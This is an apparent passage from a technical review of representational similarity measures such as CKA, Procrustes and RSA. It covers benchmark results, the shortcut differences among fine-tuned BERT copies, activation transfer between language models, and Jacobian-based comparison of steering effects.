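(Procrustes distance)² = Σᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ)²

linear CKA = Σᵢ sᵢ²tᵢ² / (√(Σᵢsᵢ⁴) √(Σᵢtᵢ⁴))

CKA depends on fourth powers, so moderate differences in the smaller components hardly register.

The same formulas show how many components one can delete before CKA reacts. If a researcher keeps only the k largest components of a layer and compares the result with the original, CKA is the square root of Σλᵢ² over the kept components divided by Σλᵢ² over all of them. For Procrustes similarity, the λᵢ are not squared. Suppose a layer of width 768 has variances in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on:

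| Components kept | Share of variance kept | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 0.997 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Deleting 758 of the 768 components removes most of the variance but lowers CKA by only 0.03. This small drop is misleading if the rest of the network relies heavily on the deleted components, so similarity scores need to be analysed and also tested against the network's behaviour.

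*ReSi* extends such tests to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, texts and images. In two of its six tests, a good measure should show less similarity as two models' predictions diverge. Three others use groups of models trained in different ways, and a good measure should show more similarity between models in the same group than between models in different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers.

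No measure did best across all the tests or all three kinds of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was always in the top half. The results for BERT models that the researchers fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews show how uneven the measures are even on one task:

| Measure | Accuracy differences | Output differences | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered training text | Layer order |
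|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The first two columns and the last contain rank correlations. The other three contain the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the score separates the groups perfectly. Higher is better in every column.

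Six of the measures ordered the layers almost perfectly, but none of the six had a significant positive correlation with differences in accuracy. All except PWCCA better tracked differences in the models' output probabilities, which is a finer test because two models can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different texts. In the shortcut test, the researchers added artificial features that gave away the label and varied how reliable these features were in training. CKA scored only 0.38 at separating models that had learned to rely on them to different degrees.

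The Procrustes score in the table is calculated after scaling each layer's activations to a total size of 1. Without this scaling, the result for random labels rose from 0.49 to 0.86, so the overall size of the activations may help to distinguish models that memorised labels from those that learned the task.

These tests cover classifiers, mostly at their last hidden layer. CKA ranked first for language on fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B models, so this ranking may not hold for the middle layers of a model that generates text.

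### Equal accuracy with different rules

Similarity measures can also reveal differences that accuracy on a standard test does not. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for judging whether the second sentence follows from the first. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the random batching of the training data. They were almost equally accurate on MNLI, but their accuracy varied widely on HANS, a test designed to detect models that use a shortcut.

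One part of HANS tests sentence pairs with overlapping words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". Some copies relied on the shared words and failed badly. Others used sentence structure and did relatively well, although they reached at most 50% on this deliberately difficult test.

Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst copies on this part of HANS and compared all 190 pairs, using only MNLI sentences. They stitched the models with the identity map. When the switch from the first model to the second came early, the stitched models lost almost no accuracy on MNLI. When more than 75% of the layers came from the first model, stitching across the two groups lowered accuracy significantly, while stitching within a group still barely lowered it. The copies therefore seem to share their early features and diverge in the last quarter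 of the network.

CKA separated the groups in the same late layers, but the paper's wording leaves the direction of the difference unclear. The paper reports that CKA between the groups significantly exceeded CKA within them. Since it defines higher CKA as greater similarity, this would literally mean that models from different groups were more alike than models from the same group, which would contradict both the stitching result and the paper's conclusion. The sentence more plausibly refers to a distance, such as 1 − CKA, but the text does not confirm this.

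The result shows that ordinary test sentences can be enough to locate a difference that appears only on unusual ones. However, Brown and colleagues already knew each copy's group and compared only the two extremes. They did not try to sort the copies by similarity alone, and the weak shortcut results for BERT in *ReSi* suggest that this would not always work.

### Similar activations and different answers

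Usama and Chang found high similarity between language models that gave different answers. Besides comparing 14 models on hard and easy problems, they grouped the results for each pair of models by their answers:

| Answers of the two models | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |
| Both correct | 0.897 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

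Pairs with different answers scored higher than pairs with the same answer, so a higher score did not indicate more similar behaviour.

The related finding, that models are more alike on hard problems, depended on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for questions about common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for commonsense. For mathematics, it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

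One proposed explanation for the main pattern is that attention spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which would make the models' activations less distinctive. In six models, this spread correlated at −0.43 on average with the number of models that solved a problem. The correlation fits the explanation, but the study did not change the attention to test whether similarity would also change.

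Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Mean CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They interpret this as models processing the input in a shared way, then producing answers in different ways. But they report a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The size of the drop may therefore depend heavily on how they divided the layers.

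Results from untrained models make the high scores less impressive. Randomly initialised versions of the 14 models had a mean CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained versions. Small-sample bias could explain much of the untrained models' score, since the formula for unrelated random layers gives a standard CKA of 0.84 for 800 inputs and a width of 4,096. This bias could not explain why the untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592, compared with 0.435 for the trained models), because it has almost no effect on neighbour scores.

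*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found the same reversal for CKA but not for neighbour overlap. In the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and at least 0.81 for untrained ones. Neighbour overlap was 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and about 0.05 for untrained ones. The author attributes the low CKA to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. The two studies used different models and texts, so an untrained baseline from one comparison may not apply to another.

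Finally, Usama and Chang tested whether shared information affects the answers. A linear classifier trained to predict one model's correctness reached 66% accuracy on another model's activations. They then deleted the directions that such a classifier uses. This changed 1.5% of answers on the problems that all 14 models had solved, though there were only five of these, and 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved.

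They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. But the evidence that they share it is weak, because always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9% accuracy. Deleting directions that predict correctness also tests something narrower than reasoning, since a model can work out an answer without representing whether that answer is right. The study's evidence that models can give different answers despite high CKA is much stronger than its evidence that the models reason differently.

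### Nearby texts and small changes in meaning

An overall score can also be high when models disagree about the texts that lie closest together. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, introduced a version of RSA that gives more weight to nearby texts. They rank the distances between all pairs of texts in each model, then calculate a weighted correlation of the ranks:

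score = Σ Wᵢⱼ ũᵢⱼ ṽᵢⱼ / √(Σ Wᵢⱼ ũᵢⱼ² × Σ Wᵢⱼ ṽᵢⱼ²)

Here ũᵢⱼ and ṽᵢⱼ are the ranks in the two models minus their weighted means. The weight Wᵢⱼ is 1 if either text is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. When k covers all the texts, every weight is 1 and the score is ordinary RSA with Spearman's correlation.

They compared 16 language models, including encoders, versions of GPT-2, and newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on two collections of web text. They used the second-to-last layer and averaged over tokens:

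| Neighbours included, as a share of all texts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 0.10 |
| 20% | about 0.31 |
| All texts | about 0.53 |

The models therefore agree much more on the broad arrangement of texts than on the order of distances among close neighbours. Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that the local score can also exceed the global one, so this pattern does not follow from the formula.

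Part of the drop may still be statistical. Pairs of close texts all have low ranks, so their ranks vary less, and the same amount of random disagreement lowers the correlation more. The rule for choosing pairs lowers it further, because a chosen pair that is far apart in one model usually has to be close in the other. A second version of the score, with weights that fall gradually with distance in both models, gave the same pattern, so the selection rule is not the only cause.

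Choosing texts by their linguistic properties gave much smaller differences. The average RSA score was 0.48 across unrelated sentences, 0.50 among paraphrases of one sentence, and 0.33 among sentences with the same syntax but different words. Models can therefore represent fairly fine distinctions similarly, depending on which distinctions the texts contain.

Wu and Khosla's second method tests which distinctions the agreement between two models depends on. Model A reads a set of sentences, and model B reads the same sentences plus an altered version of each. The researchers then correlate A's distances between sentences i and j with B's distances between the original sentence i and the altered sentence j. If the agreement depends on what was altered, this correlation is lower than the ordinary RSA score.

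| Change | Original | Altered | Effect on RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical scope | Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel. | The same sentence with "A person" instead of "Nobody" | 0.43 to 0.18 |
| Event roles | The president advised the doctor. | The doctor advised the president. | Almost none |
| Order of events | The boy kicked the ball. The ball rolled away. | The same two sentences in reverse order | Almost none |

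Changes to the syntax of embedded clauses also had almost no effect. Vocabulary may explain part of the large effect of logical scope, because "nobody" and "a person" are different words. But the effect of scope was smallest in the first layer and grew towards the middle of the network, which suggests that vocabulary doesn't explain all of it.

Models may represent who advised whom even when RSA barely reflects it. Reversing the roles may move a sentence's representation only slightly compared with its distance from sentences about other subjects, so the change has little effect on a correlation over all pairs. But the answer to "Who gave the advice?" depends on that change. Two models could have the same RSA score with a third and differ completely on this question.

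The models also had some similarity on text without meaning. When both models read lists of invented words, the RSA score was 0.31, compared with 0.34 for grammatical sentences with invented content words and 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words. Natural sentences scored highest. Wu and Khosla used correlation distance, which is not invariant to rotation, but the orderings also held for Procrustes and for linear prediction of one model's activations from the other's.

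### Moving activations from one model to another

If a similarity score measures something a model can use, passing information between models through their activations should be easier when the score is high. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. They first scaled the receiver's activations to length 1. The mapped vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own, and the map explained 88% of the variance. They then inserted the mapped vectors while the receiver answered 396 questions that required combining several facts:

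| What the receiver used at layer 16 | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| Its own, with a small amount of the mapped vectors added | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the mapped vectors | 4.9% |
| Mapped vectors only | 0.3% |
| Mapped vectors only, with their length corrected | 0.8% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0% |

Adding a small amount of the mapped vectors to the receiver's activations gave an improvement within the margin of error. Replacing the activations with the mapped vectors ruined the answers. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, which was part of the problem, but correcting their length made little difference. Reinserting the receiver's own activations with the same procedure left its accuracy unchanged, so the insertion itself did no damage.

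We can learn little from the failure to improve the answers, because the receiver already had the full question and its context, and text written by the smaller model did not help either. Both models may have been too weak for the task. The damage from full replacement is more informative, because it shows that a mapped vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the correct one and still be unusable.

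The cosine similarity of 0.97 may also overstate the match if all of the layer's activations share one large component. Comparing activations from mismatched texts would show how much of the score comes from that component. Chen and colleagues stitched other Pythia pairs into models that worked, though less well, so replacement does not always fail this badly.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* used a small nonlinear network to map activation vectors from a sender model to a receiver model, in three pairs of left-to-right models. In the first test, retrieval, the author mapped the sender's vector for each of 20 new questions and checked whether the closest of the receiver's 20 vectors belonged to the same question. In the second test, the author replaced a single activation in the receiver, at the last token of the prompt "Answer:",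 with the mapped vector and let the receiver generate text freely. The author then checked which of the 20 questions that text most resembled in the receiver's representation, and repeated the test with the vector of a wrong question as a control.

| Sender → receiver | Retrieval (chance 5%) | Generation | Generation, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
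| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Retrieval was almost equally good for all three pairs, but the mapped vector influenced the generated text for only one pair. Even for that pair, the text was usually related to the question without answering it. For example, when given the vector for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle.

The positive result is fragile because it comes from 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047 and a confidence interval from 10% to 40%. Three pairs are too few to measure how strongly similarity predicts transfer. The failures could come from the choice of layer, compressing Mistral's weights to 4 bits, or replacing only one token's activation. Still, in these two studies, a good match on recorded activations was not enough to predict what happened when a receiver used them.

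### Comparing effects on outputs

One answer to these problems is to compare what directions do to a model's output, rather than how much the inputs vary along them. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, do this with the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had developed for studying single models. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of the model's final vector for a small change in each coordinate at an earlier layer. The method has three steps:

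- At layer ℓ, calculate the Jacobian for many texts and token positions, adding up the effects on the same and later positions, and average the results into one matrix J.
- For each word t, take the vector uₜ that the model multiplies with its final vector to score that word.
- Calculate vₜ = Jᵀuₜ, the direction at layer ℓ that raises the score of word t most.

A direction's weight in this comparison no longer depends on its variance. In the squashed toy layer, the second coordinate varies very little, but if the upper layers multiplied it by 100, the word "question" would have a long vector along that coordinate.

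The angles between these vectors also predict the side effects of steering. If a researcher adds a small vector in the direction of v_s to the residual stream, the score of any other word t changes roughly in proportion to the inner product of v_t and v_s. Pushing a model towards "dog" should therefore also raise the score of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". Two models that arrange their vectors in the same shape should have the same side effects.

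Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words. They calculated the cosine between every pair of word vectors in each model, then compared the models' tables of cosines using debiased CKA. The average for models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. Shuffling the words gave 0.002. The final word vectors uₜ alone gave 0.64, and the score was still 0.57 when they replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the trained uₜ. So a large part of the similarity comes from the output vocabulary, and the trained layers add to it.

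They then tested whether a rotation could carry a steering vector from one model to another. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and applied it to 300 others. For each of these words, they steered the receiver once with the rotated vector and once with the receiver's own vector. They compared the resulting changes in the probabilities of 2,499 other words using Spearman's correlation:

| Map from sender to receiver | Middle layers | Late layers |
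|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unconstrained linear map (ridge regression) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Unconstrained linear map on uₜ, without the Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.68 |

These correlations are averages over 56 combinations of sender and receiver from different families. A rotation fitted on mismatched words gave a correlation of zero or below. The rotation's correlation is 92% of the unconstrained map's at both depths, which is the basis for the paper's claim that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering. Most of the remaining gap comes from stretching individual axes. When the rotation could also adjust for each model's variances, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77.

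The 92% does not measure the strength of steering, because Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the changes and the comparison leaves out the word that the vector is meant to promote. The ratio can be high even when steering is weak. In another of the paper's experiments, Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The rotation achieved 84% to 85% of the unconstrained map's effect, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

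When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vector for the same word, the side effects in different models had a correlation of only 0.44 to 0.45. A rotated vector can work well in the receiver because the receiver's own layers determine what happens next, so its success doesn't show that the models respond alike in their own coordinates.

Comparing effects was not clearly better than comparing activations for transferring steering vectors between language models. A rotation fitted on activations also transferred them, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an unconstrained map. The advantage of the Jacobian lens is that its vectors have a known relation to the output, so researchers can predict an effect and then check it by steering.

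The method also averages the Jacobian, which describes only small changes, over 256 short passages, or 128 for the largest models. The tests cover single words in pretrained models. Two models could have nearly the same average Jacobian, J, and still respond differently to an unusual text, so a comparison of effects also needs texts on which the behaviour being studied occurs.
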